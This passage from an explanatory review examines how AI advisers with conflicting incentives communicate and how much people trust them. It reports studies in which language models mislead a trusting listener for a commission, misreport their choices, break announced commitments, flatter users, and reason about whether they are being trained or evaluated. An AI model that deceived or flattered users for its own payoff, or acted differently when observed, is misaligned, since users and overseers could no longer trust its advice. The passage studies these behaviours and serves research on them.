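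This is not an equilibrium, because the next step would be to add 0.24, but the models stopped after one step. They behaved like Cai and Wang's senders who name the action they want, but were much more consistent.

A patient who believed "0.62" would in effect let the model set the dose, and at this bias she would lose less than she does with equilibrium advice. This is true only because the bias is small. If b were 0.4 and doses could go above 1, she would lose 0.16 by believing every report, about twice what she would lose by guessing.

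The program that played the listener could learn the adviser's bias because it had hundreds of messages paired with the true state. Many users lack such data. A family asking whether to prolong the life of a patient who has no awareness, for example, would have to learn the adviser's bias in some other way.

Even with the true states available, the scoring program could misinterpret the models' messages. In some conditions a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and give the ends of an interval in another, but the original program treated the first number in each message as a point on one scale. It gave GPT-5.5 an information score of 0.17 in a condition where the model had stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80 percent of its messages. A corrected program gave a score of 0.54. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error only by reading the messages.

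### What happened when the models learned the equilibrium

The models might have avoided intervals because they hadn't identified the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them that the equilibrium consists of intervals and gave them the number of intervals but not the boundaries. With b at 0.12, for example, a model had to work out or recall that the two intervals meet at 0.26.

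The four reasoning models often named the correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 ranged from 20 to 64 percent. The other four models almost never named one.

Another test gave the models a number of intervals that was two too high, so no equilibrium with that many intervals existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this number in 9 to 35 percent of messages and named an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did this in more than about 2 percent. GPT-5.5 mostly used the impossible number, so its earlier success could have come from calculation or from reproducing a formula that is probably in its training data.

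These results show that some models can produce strategic messages that they don't produce unprompted, but not that the models were passing up a better strategy. The hint increased the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When the listener corrects for exaggeration, vagueness only makes the dose less accurate, which increases the model's loss as well as the listener's. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test what these models would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

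### A bias in the prompt and a bias from training

A prompt that states a bias tests how a model responds to a goal it has just been given. This matters because a company can write such a goal into a sales assistant's instructions. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in tests from 2025, goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved.

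A bias from training could work differently from one set by a payoff formula. A model may treat the formula as an exercise, whereas training could give it a lasting tendency to seek some outcome. The model might also be unable to describe its trained bias, in which case it couldn't add a known amount to the true value. The good behaviour in the dose game may therefore understate the danger from a model whose bias comes from training.

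A distortion's pattern also affects how easily a patient can correct for it, and a constant shift is the easiest. If the shift were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.24 on each question, a patient who knew just its average would still lose only about 0.005. But if a trained bias led a model to recommend treatment A regardless of the evidence, the patient could not recover the missing information by subtracting a shift.

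The dose experiment still shows that a stated conflict of interest and an instruction to maximise payoff are not enough on their own to make these models vague. To study a trained bias, researchers would have to train models to favour an outcome and leave that preference out of the prompt.

### When language models mislead

Language models have misled others in several games where a false message could clearly benefit the sender. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models without instructing them to deceive. Each model chose between two actions and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player chose. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

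Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions. Eleven of the 18 did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where nobody could win anything. Eleven also did so more often when the other player had yet to choose, so a false message could influence that player's choice. These comparisons suggest that much of the misreporting was a response to incentives, not just confusion.

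The most deceptive models misreported their choice about half the time in Matching Pennies. If both choices are equally common, a report that is false half the time carries no information, which is what theory predicts when interests are strictly opposed. Models that scored better on two reasoning tests tended to adjust their misreporting more to the incentives, with most correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting, but Llama 3 70B still did so fairly often.

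These messages were about the model's own choice, not a fact the listener needed advice about. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) studies something closer to advice. One model played Maya, a restaurant consultant, and another played Alex, a tourist who wanted authentic food. Maya knew that the restaurant Luau was authentic and that its rival Coco was not, but Coco paid a 20 percent commission.

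When the listener fully trusted the adviser and both could see past consultations, three of the four models tested as advisers misled the listener in most trials, although the prompt didn't tell them to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet misled the listener in 85 percent of trials, while GPT-4o rarely did. When models tried to mislead, they succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time. In equilibrium, an adviser that wants one of two options regardless of the truth should have no influence, so the listening models departed from the theory at least as much as the advisers did.

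The set-up encouraged both results by fixing how much Alex trusted Maya and by having Maya write out a strategy before and during the conversation. The restaurant game is good evidence that a commission can be enough to make some models mislead a trusting listener, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary conversation.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied promises in repeated games. Groups of five models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. The share of announcements that models broke ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick in another. In the games with the highest rates, models had already written more than 90 percent of these breaches into their private plans.

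Experience changed how often models broke their announcements in some games but not in others. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and 6 percent in the second, while GPT-5.2 broke 90 to 100 percent throughout. In a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent of its announcements at first and more than 30 percent later.

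Broken promises were not always harmful. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that it would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which was better for the group. An announcement that is almost always false can also be highly informative to a player who knows the pattern. But in groups that mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

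One explanation that fits both the dose game and the restaurant consultant game is that the model sends the message that would give it the highest payoff if the listener believed it. In the dose game, that message still changes with the truth, so a listener who knows the model's bias can work out the truth. In the restaurant game, the message is always "Coco", so the listener learns nothing about the truth from it. If this explanation is right, how much an AI reveals depends more on the structure of its incentives than on a general tendency to be honest or deceptive. The bluffing in the Confidence Game and the cheating in the credence goods experiments are also consistent with this explanation.

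The explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o rarely took the commission, and a few words about morality stopped some models from lying. Honesty learned in training evidently matters too, but it differs between models and doesn't hold in every game.

### Advisers that learn from reward

Most of these experiments put models into games they had not trained on. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, ask what happens when an adviser learns what to say from reward alone. Their adviser is a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that plays the dose game over and over. For every combination of a state and a message, it keeps a score, which it updates after using that message in that state:

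new score = (1 − s) × old score + s × payoff just received

The number s sets how fast the algorithm learns. The algorithm sends higher-scoring messages more often, but sometimes sends a random message to test the result. The listener knows how the algorithm currently chooses messages and always responds to this in the best way.

Calvano and colleagues prove that if the adviser and user want the same action, any stable outcome of learning must be highly informative. In their main calibration, such an outcome delivers at least 98 percent of the gain from full honesty. This holds even if the algorithm starts out babbling, so an aligned adviser that learns this way does not end up in the babbling equilibrium.

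Full honesty may be impossible, though, because the algorithm's experimentation makes the listener cautious. Suppose the algorithm reports the true state 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks a message at random. A listener who receives "0.80" should choose 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Sending "0.83" instead would bring the listener's choice closer to 0.80, so the algorithm learns to exaggerate. Near the ends of the scale it cannot exaggerate any further, so it sends the same message for several states.

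If the adviser wants a higher action than the listener does, Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles. Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria are not stable under this kind of learning. In simulations, the algorithm typically used one message for all states above some threshold. Below that threshold, almost every state had its own message, but the meanings kept changing. The algorithm learned to send the message for the next state up, the listener adjusted, and the algorithm moved up again. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium.

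Like the experiments with people and the dose game with language models, these simulations suggest that equilibrium theory is too pessimistic about advisers with a moderate bias. But the simulated listener always knows what each message currently means. After every update, a real user would have to relearn what the messages mean from cases where the truth came out.

The result also depends on a reward that varies with the truth. If training rewarded an adviser for the same action in every state, a message's score would not depend on the truth, and the adviser would end up babbling.

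A simple algorithm of this kind learns only from the payoff it has just received. More capable models may also reason about the training itself. OpenAI observed that in some scenarios, by the end of capabilities training, a model's reasoning about its situation had become so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell whether it thought it was in training or in an alignment evaluation.

If a model chose its answers in training to influence its successors, it would not simply learn whatever the reward favoured, and its answers would be messages to its developers as well as to users. OpenAI's observation is a reason not to assume that every model learns as Calvano and colleagues' algorithm does, though it doesn't show that any model chooses its answers this way.

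### Assistants that are wrong again and again

The theory makes assumptions about listeners as well as advisers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an assistant's record affects people's trust in it. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

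In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participants | Participant's view before the fifth conversation | Correct answers shown | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
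|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 128 students | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 420 students, about half of whom had conversations | Right, and 95% confident on average | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The same experiment | Right, and 95% confident on average | No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers trusted the unreliable assistant less, while those who didn't see them trusted it about as much as the reliable one. In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. When participants had no feedback and the assistant had already misled them four times, it persuaded nearly half of them to give up a correct answer they had been confident about.

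Whether 61 percent shows too much trust depends on what participants believed at the start. Suppose a participant initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After the assistant gets four out of four answers wrong, she should think it has a one in six chance of being right next time. But if she starts with as much trust as someone who has seen it get eight out of ten questions right, the chance after those four wrong answers is 8 in 14, or 57 percent. Some participants may have had that much trust from using other AI systems. The result without feedback is harder to defend as a guide to real decisions, though a person who never learns the right answers has little evidence for revising her trust.

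Users' trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw mistakes. In many reputation models, by contrast, an adviser has to earn influence. A misaligned AI therefore has less reason to build up a good record before exploiting users' trust.

Participants could not tell whether an assistant was misleading them or mistaken. After seeing the correct answers, those with the consistently wrong assistant rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Participants without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the helpful one, but they still followed the unhelpful assistant's advice in the fifth conversation.

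The fourth experiment, with 386 people recruited online, compared AI advisers with human ones and showed everyone the correct answers. Over all five conversations, AI advisers got people to agree with them 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. A perfect record helped AI advisers much more than human ones. In the last conversation, AI advisers persuaded 90 percent of people if they had always been right and 55 percent if they had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent.

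Participants' own knowledge gave them some protection. Across the experiments, some AI advisers had no record yet, and others had a record that was unrelated to whether they were now right. When participants were 50 percent confident in their own answers, these advisers did barely better arguing for true answers than for false ones. At 90 percent confidence, arguing for the truth gave an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People usually seek advice because they are unsure, so they may have little of this protection. Early flattery was also associated with successful persuasion, but the experiments didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't show that it was the cause.

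### A decision with no right answer

On many personal and moral questions, people can't learn whether an adviser is right, however long they use it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied one such decision in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, they talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or had no discussion. The study included 572 people, about 150 of whom acted as advisers.

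People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. They also found it more sycophantic, which was consistent with an analysis of the conversations. The AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. People who found an adviser more sycophantic tended to think it was less manipulative.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The figures are consistent with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raising them by about £1.

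These results don't mean that people had learned to discount the AI. In conversation, it moved towards what users already had in mind, so they had little to resist. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. Users would not have learned from its advice what it would choose on its own.

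### Whether people discount enough

The theory assumes that listeners know the adviser's motive and work out what its messages mean. Neither of these experiments with AI advisers tested that directly. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the conversations that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not tell them it had an answer to defend. In the other experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 had no stake in the donation. A direct test would tell users that an AI earns a commission on treatment A and measure whether they trust a recommendation of A less than one of B.

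Experiments with human advisers suggest that people would adjust their trust in the right direction but not by the right amount. Cai and Wang's receivers trusted messages less as the conflict of interest grew, but still more than equilibrium theory predicts. The extra trust was partly justified, because senders also revealed more than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews this research and notes that receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes discount them too heavily.

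On present evidence, users don't reliably discount AI advice as much as the theory requires, and the problem is worst when they get no feedback. This undermines the reassuring half of the sceptics' argument, that a listener can't do worse on average than if she ignored the adviser. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, every participant had the right answer before the last conversation with the assistant, and 42 percent gave it up afterwards.

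A trust region set beforehand could protect people who misjudge an adviser. The family deciding about a relative's treatment would need this protection more than most users, because participants learned to distrust a bad assistant only by seeing the correct answers, which the family does not have.
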